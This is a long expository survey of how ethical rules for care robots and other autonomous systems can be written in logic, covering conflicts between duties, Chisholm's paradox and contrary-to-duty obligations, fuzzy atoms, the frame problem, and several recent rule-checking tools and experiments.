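When the tool finds a conflict, people still have to understand it. Kolyakov and colleagues tested a version that shows only the conditions relevant to the conflict, which removed more than 80% of the values on display. All four people who tried it settled a conflict faster than with the old version.

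### Ranking and rewriting

Asimov's laws settle conflicts by a fixed ranking, with preventing harm to humans at the top. In classical logic, designers can build such a ranking into the rules by giving each lower rule an exception for every higher rule it might clash with. For example, if the freezing rule outranks residents' requests, rule 2 becomes a ∧ d ∧ ¬f → w. Designers cannot express the ranking by adding a premise that one rule outranks another. Alternatively, a program outside the logic can collect all the duties the robot proves and discard the lower-ranked ones. This works only if the formulas for conflicting duties do not contradict each other.

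The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to any fixed ranking of moral rules because it is hard to believe that one rule should always override another. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that you should not return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind, and most people agree that preventing harm matters more here than repaying a debt. But if the harm is slight and the promise important, keeping the promise may matter more.

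The other objection is that a rule can conflict with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi camp guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. The same duty requires her to save each child. A care robot could face a milder version if Maria and her roommate fell at the same time. Asimov's first law would require it to help both, and the two lower laws would not help it choose.

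*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible ranking, used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. The priorities form a pre-order, so designers can leave some rules tied or uncompared. A care robot with a rulebook like this could go first to whichever resident was in more danger, but it would still need a way to break the tie if both were in equal danger. Wherever the designers rank one rule above another, the objection about slight harms and important promises applies again.

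Rewriting the rules allows more detail, because it can give a duty priority in some circumstances and not in others. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, do this for medication, where respecting a person's autonomy can conflict with preventing harm. They ask stakeholders how the urgency of the medicine should affect the choice, and write the answers as rules with exceptions.

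The drawback is that somebody has to find each conflict and think about it. ALMI had 39 rules, which makes 741 pairs to check, and some conflicts involve three rules at once. Ranking the rules takes less work and covers conflicts nobody foresaw, though it may settle them badly.

### Weighing duties

W. D. Ross called duties "prima facie", meaning that each counts for or against an act but can be outweighed by another. If you have promised to clean your parents' gutters and a friend to whom you owe a favour is stranded at the roadside, you have to judge which duty is stronger in that case. Ross gave no method for this beyond intuition, which is little help in programming a robot.

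Anderson and Anderson (2009), in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, tried to learn the missing method from examples. They had already written a program that followed utilitarianism, but they moved to Ross's approach because, as they explain in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (2011), utilitarianism leaves out rights and what people deserve.

In a common medical dilemma, a competent adult refuses a treatment that his doctor recommends, and the doctor can either accept his decision or try again to change his mind. The doctor has three relevant duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid causing or allowing harm (nonmaleficence), and to promote the patient's welfare (beneficence). Each option gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a strong violation to +2 for strong fulfilment, with 0 if the duty is not involved.

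In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands the consequences, and the complications it would prevent are unlikely to be severe. The scores are:

| | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept his decision | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

According to the Andersons, medical ethicists agree that the doctor should accept the patient's decision. Adding the scores would give the opposite answer, because accepting totals 0 and trying again totals +1. The program therefore had to find another way to combine them.

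A dilemma of this type has 18 possible sets of scores. The Andersons gave a machine-learning program the correct answers to four, and it produced a principle that gave the correct answers to the other 14: the doctor should challenge the decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. In first-order logic, with x for a patient's decision, this is:

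∀x ((¬FullyAutonomous(x) ∧ (AnyHarm(x) ∨ SevereLoss(x))) → Challenge(x))

The result is an ordinary conditional that involves no weighing, and any theorem prover can use it. It also ranks full autonomy above preventing harm. If the patient's decision is fully autonomous, the doctor accepts it however much harm will follow.

The Andersons think nobody had stated this principle before, though it was implicit in the ethicists' judgements. They used it in MedEthEx, which advises people who face the dilemma, and EthEl, which reminds patients to take their medicine and decides when a refusal is serious enough to report to a supervisor. Getting 14 out of 14 right is a good result, but the problem was very small, with one type of dilemma, two options and three duties that the Andersons had chosen in advance. They planned to let the program add duties or finer scores whenever ethicists gave different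 answers to two cases with identical scores.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object that the method relies on moral intuition throughout. Intuitions shift with irrelevant details of the situation, and they doubt that ethicists' intuitions are better than anyone else's. They admit that their evidence about ethicists is indirect, because it concerns whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs.

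Their criticism of the scores is more convincing. In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient does not want to take a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, and the system has to decide whether to notify a supervisor. Notifying gets −2 for autonomy, although it does not stop the patient from doing anything he plans to do. He may just prefer that the supervisor not know. If going against that preference does not violate his autonomy, the intuition behind the −2 has decided the case before the system weighs anything.

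Hooker and Kim also imagine a company that frames an innocent manager for fraud, to the benefit of ten thousand other people. They argue that violating her autonomy would need a score of −10,001 to outweigh a benefit of 10,000, but only −2 if one person benefited. It is strange for her autonomy to depend on how many people gain from violating it. This is a good argument against adding up scores, but it does not work against the principle that the Andersons' program learned, which adds nothing up and never lets a benefit override a fully autonomous decision.

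Hooker and Kim's alternative tests the reasons for an action. Suppose someone steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everybody with those reasons stole watches, shops would lock up their watches and he could no longer get away with it, so his reasons fail the test. An action must also not interfere with other people's plans unless they have given informed consent. Among the actions that pass both tests, the agent picks one that it can rationally believe will do the most good. This ranks autonomy above welfare. Hooker and Kim say that their method leaves people to judge only matters of fact. But the programmer still has to identify the real reasons for an action and judge what it would be rational to believe, and people could disagree about both.

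### Asking a person

The Andersons would not let machines act where ethicists disagree about the right thing to do. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to choose anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice.

The strength of this reply depends on how much time the robot has. If Maria asks for an open window in freezing weather, the robot can ask a nurse, and at worst she spends a few minutes in stuffy air. During a fire, the ALMI robot has two minutes to call, and the person on the floor has already refused. Referral works when waiting is harmless and somebody is there to answer. For all other cases, the designers have to choose a default beforehand, which still requires them to rank the duties.

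### Whether every conflict has a right answer

Designers who try to settle a conflict usually assume it has a right answer, as Kant, Mill and Ross did. Since the 1960s, however, several philosophers have argued that some dilemmas are genuine, meaning that the agent ought to do each of two things but cannot do both, and neither duty overrides the other.

The philosopher Donald Davidson attributed the problem to the form in which people state moral principles. Suppose a lie will save a life, and the principles are written as universal conditionals, such as ∀x (Lie(x) → Wrong(x)) and ∀x (SavesLife(x) → ¬Wrong(x)). Together with the facts, they entail that the lie is both wrong and not wrong. True premises cannot entail a contradiction, so at least one principle is false when written this way, even though both seem to express something true.

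Davidson concluded that moral principles are not universal conditionals. He wrote the principle about lying as pf(Wx, Lx), which means that an act's being a lie prima facie makes it wrong. He compared this to weather forecasting, where a falling barometer makes rain likely and a red evening sky makes it unlikely. Someone who observes both cannot conclude that rain is both likely and unlikely, because each observation supports a forecast only relative to itself.

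This removes the contradiction, but it is bad news for a robot that acts only on proofs. From pf principles it can prove that an act is wrong in view of its being a lie, and right in view of its saving a life. It can never prove that the act is simply wrong. To get there, a person has to judge how all the reasons add up, and Davidson knew of no general formula for that. (John Horty has since treated such principles as defaults in a nonmonotonic logic.)

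A defender of the classical method can reply that the compiled curtain rule is a universal conditional and does not contradict itself. Davidson's argument counts against short principles like "lying is wrong", but a longer one that includes all its exceptions might still be true. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that acceptable moral principles have no exceptions. Davidson did not believe that morality reduces to a single principle of this kind. The reply seems good enough for a robot that only opens curtains, but nobody has written the corresponding rule for lying.

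Bas van Fraassen defended the possibility of genuine moral dilemmas. He complained that standard deontic logic excludes them by assumption, and he rejected the idea that what ought to be is always whatever is better on the whole. He thought that when two duties conflict and neither outcome is better, both duties may still hold.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two arguments that this leads to contradiction. Suppose the robot ought to help Maria (○A) and ought to help her roommate (○B), but cannot do both. One argument runs:

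1. ○A and ○B (the dilemma)
2. If the robot does B, it does not do A (it cannot do both)
3. ○¬A (from ○B and 2, if whatever an obligatory act makes unavoidable is also obligatory)
4. ¬○¬A (from ○A and the axiom against conflicting duties)

The other uses different principles:

1. ○A and ○B (the dilemma)
2. ○(A ∧ B) (if the robot ought to do each, it ought to do both)
3. The robot can do both (if it ought to do something, it can)
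4. The robot cannot do both (the dilemma)

Van Fraassen and Bernard Williams answered the argument about doing both by rejecting step 2, which philosophers call agglomeration. But rejecting it completely also blocks harmless inferences. If the robot ought to bring Maria her tablet and ought to bring her water, it should be able to conclude that it ought to bring both. Beirlaen's *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* therefore keeps agglomeration but makes it conditional on the principle that "ought" implies "can".

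This does not block the argument that ends in ○¬A and ¬○¬A, because that argument does not use agglomeration. The encyclopedia describes it as the stronger argument because its principles are harder to give up. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reject the principle behind its step 3.

Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, accepts that some conflicts have no solution but denies that they are dilemmas. In his view, the only real obligation then is ○(A ∨ B), to help one or the other. This fits many ordinary cases. If a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning people, few would say that she does wrong whichever she saves. It is harder to accept that Sophie did nothing wrong, but examples alone cannot prove that dilemmas exist, because one duty may be stronger even when a person cannot tell which.

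The robot has to move towards one of the two residents whichever philosopher is right, and going to the nearer one is a reasonable way to break the tie. The dispute matters more for what the robot does afterwards. On Brink's view, a robot that has helped Maria has done everything it ought to have done, while on van Fraassen's it has also failed her roommate. If van Fraassen is right, the rule base has to include both duties without the axiom against conflicts, and it may need further rules about what the robot owes the roommate, such as an apology. Duties that arise from failing another duty have logical problems too, including Chisholm's paradox.

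## Deciding what to do after a duty has been broken

If the robot helps Maria and leaves her roommate on the floor, it may owe the roommate an apology. This would be a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises when someone violates another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples: if you have hurt a friend you should apologise, and if you return books late you must pay a fine.

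Even a robot that never breaks a duty needs rules for what to do after one has been broken, because the people around it will break theirs. Bringsjord and colleagues list this problem first among those that threaten their method. Their requirements for robots don't cover situations in which something wrong has already happened. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, expect robots to break rules too, and design for it.

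The intensive-care example shows what can happen otherwise. Its proof assumes that both robots always meet their stringent duties. Suppose code O* is in force and R1 switches off its patient's life support anyway. If R2 adds this fact to its premises, they entail both that R1 switched off the life support and that it did not. R2 can then prove anything, including that it may withhold the painkiller from its own patient.

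### Chisholm's paradox

Dropping that assumption does not solve the problem, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbour. Bringsjord and colleagues set it in a hospital, where Jones is a surgeon. Let s mean that Jones performs a lifesaving operation, and let t mean that he tells the patient he will.

1. ○s (he ought to operate)
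2. ○(s → t) (it ought to be that he tells the patient if he operates)
3. ¬s → ○¬t (if he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will)
4. ¬s (he doesn't operate)

All four could easily be true together, and Bringsjord and colleagues would bet that this has happened in some hospital. But standard deontic logic yields a contradiction:

5. ○s → ○t (from 2, by the axiom that distributes ○ over "if … then")
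6. ○t (from 1 and 5)
7. ○¬t (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬○¬t (from 6, by the axiom against conflicting duties)

Jones has done wrong, but it is obvious what he should do about telling the patient. He is not in a moral dilemma, so the contradiction comes from the notation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* describes lines 6 and 7 as two ways to "detach" a duty from a conditional. Line 6 does this using another duty, and line 7 using a fact. A robot has uses for both, since it needs to work out what a duty will involve before anyone acts on it, and to respond to what people have done.

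Giving up the axiom against conflicts removes line 8 but leaves Jones with a duty to tell the patient and a duty not to. In standard deontic logic without that axiom, these two duties still imply that everything is obligatory. Lines 1 and 7 also imply ○(s ∧ ¬t), that Jones ought to operate without telling the patient, which line 2 was meant to exclude. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this sort of result the "pragmatic oddity". In its example, you ought to keep your promise and also apologise for breaking it.

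### The same sentences in first-order logic

The predicate Ought from the section on writing rules seems to avoid all this. Let j name Jones, and let Does(j, operate) mean that he operates:

1. Ought(j, operate)
2. Does(j, operate) → Ought(j, tell)
3. ¬Does(j, operate) → Ought(j, refrain(tell))
4. ¬Does(j, operate)

These are consistent. Lines 3 and 4 imply that Jones ought to refrain from telling the patient, which is right, and nothing implies that he ought to tell.

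However, line 2 is now trivial. An ordinary conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so line 2 follows from line 4. Line 4 also implies "if Jones operates, he ought to set fire to the ward". The robot could delete line 2 without losing any conclusions. This formalisation therefore fails the standard set in *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016), which holds that the four sentences should be logically independent as well as consistent.

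A general rule for all surgeons, ∀x (Does(x, operate) → Ought(x, tell)), does better, because one surgeon's failure to operate does not imply it. But it may still be useless in practice, because Jones has to tell the patient before he operates, and the robot cannot apply the rule until it has established that he does operate. His duty to operate does not satisfy the rule's condition, so a robot that reminds surgeons of their duties might remind him too late.

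To fix this, the designers can put the whole conditional inside the "ought", by giving it a name:

2. Ought(j, if(operate, tell))

Line 4 no longer implies line 2, but the prover can do nothing with line 2 either, because it treats if(operate, tell) as just another name. The designers have to import the deontic axioms:

5. ∀x∀p∀q ((Ought(x, if(p, q)) ∧ Ought(x, p)) → Ought(x, q))
6. ∀x∀p (Ought(x, p) → ¬Ought(x, refrain(p)))

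With these, the contradiction returns:

7. Ought(j, tell) (from 1, 2 and 5)
8. Ought(j, refrain(tell)) (from 3 and 4)
9. ¬Ought(j, refrain(tell)) (from 6 and 7)

So the first-order version was consistent only because it could not reason from one duty to another. Monotonicity is part of the problem. While Jones may still operate, the robot is right to conclude that he ought to tell the patient. Once Jones has decided not to operate, the robot should drop that conclusion, but it can't, because adding facts in a monotonic logic never removes an earlier conclusion.

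### Conditional obligation

The operator ○ takes account only of acceptable worlds. Jones operates in all of them, so they give no guidance on what he should do if he doesn't. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) argues that dividing worlds into ideal and non-ideal is too crude. Someone who breaks a duty and then does the next best thing is still in an imperfect world, but a better one than if they had broken both duties. A logic for such cases needs several levels:

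| What Jones does | Rank |
|---|---|
| operates and tells the patient | best |
| operates without telling the patient | second |
| neither operates nor says he will | third |
| says he will operate, and doesn't | worst |

A conditional, or dyadic, obligation O{B|A} can then mean that B holds in the best of the worlds where A holds. Jones operates in the best worlds overall. He tells the patient in the best worlds where he operates, so O{t|s}, and says nothing in the best worlds where he doesn't, so O{¬t|¬s}. All of Chisholm's sentences are true, and none follows from the others. They don't settle whether operating without telling the patient is better than doing neither, so somebody has to decide that. Operating seems better, since a life is at stake.

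This remedy does not require a nonmonotonic logic. Learning that Jones will not operate removes none of the conditional duties. Designers can even write them in first-order logic by treating worlds as objects, as they can for ○. If AsGood(v, u) means that world v is at least as good as world u, then O{B|A} becomes:

∀v ((A(v) ∧ ∀u (A(u) → AsGood(v, u))) → B(v))

The cost is that somebody has to supply the ranking, and for a nursing home it would need far more than four rows.

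The robot also has to work out from its conditional duties what it should do now. If it can detach duties from both facts and other duties without restriction, it will again derive that Jones ought to tell the patient and ought not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a system by José Carmo and Andrew Jones that uses two kinds of "ought". An actual duty to do B follows from O{B|A} only if A is fixed, given what people have decided, and B is still open. An ideal duty requires A to be fixed whatever anyone decides. Once the surgeon has decided not to operate, his actual duty is not to tell the patient, but his ideal duty is to operate and tell the patient. *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* (2018) makes a similar distinction and uses it to define a violation, which occurs when something ideally ought to be the case and is not, but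 could have been in ideal circumstances.

The encyclopedia objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings, and that the ideal and actual duties cannot both guide action when nobody can fulfil both. These objections matter less for a robot, since its designers can have it act on actual duties and use ideal ones to record what went wrong. A more practical worry is that if the robot's own decisions count as fixed, a robot that decides to ignore the roommate no longer has an actual duty to help her, and may owe her only the apology. Its designers should count something as fixed only when the robot can no longer change it.

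Another approach assigns the two duties to different times. This works for Jones, whose duty to tell the patient ends when he decides not to operate. It doesn't work for Forrester's paradox, which *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) also discusses. In that paradox, one ought not to kill, but if one does kill, one ought to do it gently. Killing gently is still killing, so both duties concern the same act at the same moment.

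Some nonmonotonic systems avoid the contradiction by letting a fact cancel a duty. In *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, a duty has to be consistent with the facts, so once Jones fails to operate, his duties to operate and to tell both drop out. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) writes norms as constraints that other conditions can preempt. In Chisholm's original case, this makes it acceptable for the man either to go and say he is coming or to do neither. Both approaches give sensible advice on what to do next, but a robot that has dropped the original duty needs a separate record that Jones broke it to infer that anyone owes the patient an explanation.

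### "Do this; failing that, do that"

Defeasible deontic logic, a nonmonotonic logic designed for legal reasoning, has an operator for fallback duties, ⊗, which Waldner and colleagues call the compensatory operator. The formula b₁ ⊗ b₂ ⊗ b₃ means that the robot ought to do b₁. If the facts show that it has not, it ought to do b₂, and if it fails to do that too, b₃. In Waldner and colleagues' simulation, a robot arm ought to keep a cube out of a forbidden square and move it out if it gets in.

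Suppose a care robot ought to give Maria her tablet by eight o'clock. Failing that, it ought to tell the nurse, and failing that, to phone the doctor. First-order logic can imitate this chain if the designers name violations explicitly:

- ∀x∀a ((Ought(x, a) ∧ ¬Does(x, a)) → Violated(x, a))
- Ought(r, giveTablet)
- Violated(r, giveTablet) → Ought(r, tellNurse)
- Violated(r, tellNurse) → Ought(r, phoneDoctor)

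The same definition of a violation applies to every duty, and the other formulas are ordinary conditionals. The formulas remain consistent when the robot breaks a duty, even with the axiom against conflicting duties, because the three actions are different.

This imitation handles only half of Chisholm's problem. It can express that Jones ought to keep quiet if he violates his duty to operate, but it cannot express what that duty would have involved unless the designers bring back the axioms that caused the contradiction.

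It also requires the robot to prove that something did not happen. The Datalog monitor that Mirani describes uses negation as failure, reporting a violation when it has inferred a duty but has not observed the required action. If the log entry for Maria's tablet arrives late, the monitor reports a violation that never happened. This does little harm in Mirani's system, which uses violations only to raise warnings, but a robot that phoned the doctor at every gap in its log would soon annoy people with needless calls.

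To infer from a missing log entry that the robot did not give the tablet, a classical prover needs a further premise, such as that the log is complete up to eight o'clock. Deadlines make such premises safer, because if the robot had not given the tablet by eight, that remains true whatever happens later. A logic that never withdraws conclusions therefore does no harm here.

The original duty also needs a deadline. Because the logic is monotonic, the robot can still prove Ought(r, giveTablet) after it has told the nurse. If the nurse gives Maria her tablet and the robot then acts on its old duty, Maria gets a double dose. The designers have to write the deadline into the action, so that the duty is to give the tablet by eight, which the robot can no longer do at nine.

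### What the rule tools support

The SLEEC language has the keyword "otherwise" for fallbacks. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a firefighting drone in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. When the drone's camera starts and a person is nearby, the drone must sound an alarm within two seconds. If it doesn't, perhaps because its loudspeaker is broken, it must go home.

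Fallbacks can conflict with other rules, just as ordinary duties can. Another example rule forbids the drone to go home for five minutes after it sounds the alarm. Suppose it sounds the alarm, and a minute later the operator restarts the camera near someone and the loudspeaker fails. The drone then has to go home at once and also stay away for four more minutes.

"Unless" cannot replace "otherwise" in a rule about what to do after a duty has been broken. Suppose the designers write "give the tablet by eight, unless you have not given it by eight, in which case tell the nurse". The compiled rule creates a duty to give the tablet only if the robot does give it, so a robot that never gave Maria her tablet would never have had a duty to give it.

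Feng and colleagues translate "otherwise" into first-order logic with an explicit formula for the violation. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) has an example from a hospital, where a robot must examine a patient within 30 minutes, otherwise visit the patient within 5 minutes of the missed deadline. Slightly simplified, this becomes:

∀x (Trigger(x) → (∃y (Examine(y) ∧ time(x) ≤ time(y) ≤ time(x) + 30) ∨ ∃z (Visit(z) ∧ time(x) + 30 ≤ time(z) ≤ time(x) + 35)))

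The simplified rule leaves out the condition that the robot missed the examination. It is still equivalent to the original, because if the robot did examine the patient, the first half of the "or" is already true. Under this rule, the robot can either examine the patient or visit later, so a robot that always visits and never examines anyone complies. If the designers want the examination to be more than an option, they have to record missed examinations separately and attach some consequence to them.

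Such translations are also easy to get wrong. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) reports that the developers of a second encoding, for a different solver, found a few soundness bugs in the first-order encoding that Feng and colleagues' tool uses. Several rounds of fixes to both the tool and the solver followed.

Other tools have no fallback construct. The compilation in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* covers only "unless". Mirani and colleagues state that their extension of FRET does not yet support contrary-to-duty obligations.

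Even in Feng and colleagues' language, only a duty to do something by a deadline can have a fallback. A ban can come last in a chain of fallbacks but cannot have a fallback of its own, so designers cannot use "otherwise" to write "do not open the curtains while she is undressed; failing that, close them at once". They can instead write a separate rule that requires the robot to close the curtains whenever it has opened them while a resident is undressed.

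But if the other rules always forbid that opening of the curtains, the checker will report the new rule as a vacuous conflict, because only a violation triggers it. Designers who trust the report might delete the only rule that would get the curtains closed again.

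## Supplying the facts and predicted effects that the rules need

A rule requiring the robot to close the curtains again when a resident is undressed helps only if the robot detects that the curtains are open and that she is undressed. In the formulas, letters such as d ("Maria is dressed") were given as true or false. In a working robot, software has to assign these values, and a valid proof that starts from a wrong value can lead to the wrong act.

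### From a camera image to a letter

Logicians call a basic statement like d an atom, because it has no smaller statements inside it. To produce one, a robot typically runs the camera image through a trained classifier, which gives a score, say 0.83 for "dressed". The robot then compares the score with a threshold to choose d or ¬d. The prover receives only d or ¬d, so it treats a score of 0.51 the same as 0.99.

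The rules don't specify how the robot gets its atoms. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* gives the example of a temperature rule, which a robot without a thermometer can follow if it can get the reading from elsewhere. This lets designers use the same rules on different machines. But the paper warns that telling subtly different situations apart may take too much computing power.

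### Terms that come in degrees

"Highly distressed" would be a problem even with perfect sensors, because *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* encodes the whole phrase as one atom, h. Maria's distress may build up over an hour, but h switches from false to true at a single moment. The designers also cannot use h to write separate rules for mild and severe distress, such as having the robot fetch a nurse when the distress is mild.

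*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. It estimates distress from the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate below 60 is low, 90 to 153 is medium, and above 180 is high. A rate between two of these bands belongs partly to each. If membership changes linearly between the bands, as in the functions the paper adopts, 170 beats a minute is medium to degree 0.37 and high to degree 0.63.

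Fuzzy rules then combine the four measurements. One of them makes distress high if the user is old and all three vital signs are high. Each rule i has a typical distress value Dᵢ (0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium, 0.8 for high) and a weight wᵢ, which is the lowest of its four degrees of membership. The overall score is the weighted average:

D* = Σ Dᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In the paper's example D* comes to 0.635. The threshold is 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains although the user is undressed.

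The fuzzy score changes gradually with the vital signs, which is an improvement on a separate cut-off for each of them. But the robot still has to open the curtains or leave them shut, so its decision changes abruptly at 0.6. The paper interprets the user's score of 0.635 as high distress, although it is slightly closer to the typical value for medium. With a threshold of 0.65, the robot would have refused the same user.

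Somebody also has to assign a distress level to each combination of age group and vital signs. With three age groups and three levels for each of three vital signs, there are 81 combinations. (The paper's figure of 243 counts all three possible answers for each combination.) Even then, vital signs are an imperfect guide to distress, because a resident's pulse may race just from climbing the stairs and may not race when the resident is quietly in despair.

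A single true-or-false atom loses the degrees of distress, but designers can keep them in classical first-order logic by choosing a different signature. They can add a function for the distress score and write ∀x (distress(x) > 0.6 → HighlyDistressed(x)). Another rule can use the same score with a lower threshold. According to *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, the SLEEC language accepts numbers and points on a scale as well as true-or-false values. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) has a rule about falls with the exception "emergencyLevel>L4".

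A degree of truth is also different from a probability. If Maria is wearing only a nightshirt, she may be half dressed, and a better camera won't change that. If she is behind frosted glass, the probability that she is fully dressed may be one half, and a better view would show whether she is. The fuzzy method handles the first case and assumes that the robot has already identified the clothes.

### The soda-can towers

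Many moral rules concern an action's effects, so the robot needs predictions as well as facts. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), imagines a robot whose only moral rule is that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. A red tower in the room belongs to somebody who is away.

When the operator orders the robot to knock down the red tower of cans, it refuses. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives through the cans. The robot had the right rule and information about whose tower it was, but no premise stating that driving forward into a tower knocks it down. The designers can add that premise, but they then have to consider a red tower hidden behind another, or a neighbouring tower that topples onto the red one. Every new ability, such as throwing things, adds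 more cases.

The operator can also give the robot false facts. One version of the robot believes whatever people tell it, so the operator says that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. The next version trusts its own sensors, so the operator claims that the owner has given him the tower. A third version stops believing anyone who has given a forbidden order. This stops the operator's tricks, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest person who gave such an order after mixing up two towers and wants to explain.

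Briggs suggests that the robot ask whether the operator knows the rule, understands what the command will do, and still wants it done, but he admits that it is hard to judge people's honesty from their answers. A robot that uses a classical prover must also keep its premises from contradicting each other, as they would if it stored the operator's claim that the tower is green alongside its own observation that the tower is red, and knew that no tower is both. It has to decide whether to believe the operator or its own observation before it adds anything to the rule base.

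### What an action leaves alone

Suppose the robot sees that Maria is dressed and then crosses the room to the curtains. To prove that it ought to open them when it gets there, it needs the premise that she is still dressed. In classical logic, this doesn't follow unless the designers add a premise that crossing the room doesn't change whether she is dressed. Without that premise, there is a counter-model in which she is undressed by the time the robot arrives.

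A frame axiom is a premise stating that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that designers need almost M × N frame axioms for M actions and N properties, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. A robot with 40 actions and 50 changeable properties would need nearly 2,000. The need for so many axioms is called the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969.

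People avoid this by assuming that things stay as they are unless they have reason to think otherwise. According to the encyclopedia, monotonicity is the main obstacle to formalising that assumption, because the assumption has open-ended exceptions and classical logic cannot express such a rule.

Ray Reiter found a way to stay within classical logic in 1991, by closing the list of exceptions. He used the situation calculus, in which do(α, s) names the situation that results from doing action α in situation s. For each property that can change, called a fluent, the designers list everything that can make it true and everything that can make it false. They combine the two lists in a successor-state axiom. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (1999), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, work through an axiom for fragile objects that break. A similar one for the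 towers, leaving out the condition that the action is possible, is:

∀x∀α∀s (Down(x, do(α, s)) ↔ ((α = forward ∧ Ahead(x, s)) ∨ (Down(x, s) ∧ α ≠ rebuild(x))))

The double arrow means "if and only if". A tower is down after an action exactly when the robot has just driven into it, or when it was already down and the action was not rebuilding it. From this the robot can prove that going straight will knock over the tower ahead and that turning left will leave a standing tower standing. The variable α covers every action, so designers need only about one axiom per fluent, as *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) explains. The example therefore needs about 50 axioms instead of nearly 2,000. *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) calls the result a monotonic solution to the frame problem.

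The method depends on the lists being complete. The axiom above omits that one falling tower can knock over another. So a robot about to drive into a green tower next to the red one can prove that the red tower will stay up. This is worse than having no prediction, because a robot that could prove nothing about the red tower might stop and ask.

Bacchus and colleagues assume that no general constraints link the fluents, because such constraints can produce indirect effects that are missing from the lists. *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) builds indirect effects into the axioms for a restricted class of theories. The designers could also add the falling neighbour by hand if they thought of it.

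A nonmonotonic robot would make the same mistake if it had no rule about neighbouring towers, because it would assume by default that the red tower stays up. Designers can correct the nonmonotonic robot by adding the missing rule as a premise, but they have to replace the classical robot's axiom.

Even correct predictions may not settle the moral question. Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (2024), use successor-state axioms to check whole plans against moral principles. In their example, a robot in a burning building can evacuate the employees, put out the fire or call the fire department. People get hurt unless it evacuates them first, and the building suffers more damage unless it tackles the fire first. If injuries and damage count equally, a principle against causing new harm allows only plans that start with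 the evacuation. A principle of removing existing harm allows only plans that start with putting out the fire, so a principle that combines the two allows no plan.

### Noticing which facts matter

The technical frame problem is "more-or-less solved", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but philosophers see a wider problem in how a robot can tell which of the countless facts about a room are relevant to what it is doing without going through them all. When it takes a cup from a cupboard, for example, it also moves any spoon in the cup. Briggs worries that a robot trying to foresee every way its operator might trick it would be too busy to do its job.

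There is some evidence that noticing the relevant facts is harder than knowing the norms. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, gave AI models first-person images of 550 simulated everyday scenes. In each, the model could reach its goal either by respecting an unstated social norm or by breaking it, for example by using a crosswalk or cutting straight across the road. They tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, with several kinds of help:

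| What the model received besides the images and the goal | How often it followed the norm |
|---|---|
| nothing | 21.6% |
| five general norms retrieved from a large collection | 24.5% |
| a description of the relevant facts, with no norm | 67.1% |
| the specific norm for the scene | 70.4% |

Describing the facts helped almost as much as stating the norm. However, the people who wrote the descriptions had already done the difficult part, which is picking out what mattered. Zhao and colleagues also did not separately check whether the retrieved norms were relevant. Still, these models do not decide by proof, so noticing what matters is not a difficulty only for logic.

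### A robot arm and a forbidden square

Waldner and colleagues measured how much worse a rule-following robot performs when its facts and predictions are wrong. In their simulation, an arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a 3×3 grid of squares, each 13.3 cm wide. The arm has to move the cube from an outer square to the opposite one, and no part of the cube may enter the centre square without permission. They ran each version of the robot 400 times, with 50 variations for each of eight starting squares.

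The robot has a camera image and the position of its own arm, but it is not given the cube's position. A learned model predicts the result of each possible push, and a small trained program called a probe reads the cube's position from that prediction. This position determines whether the atom "the cube is in the centre" is true. The rules are written in a nonmonotonic logic because they include exceptions. For example, if the cube reaches a yellow square before crossing the centre, a sign turns green and the centre is open.

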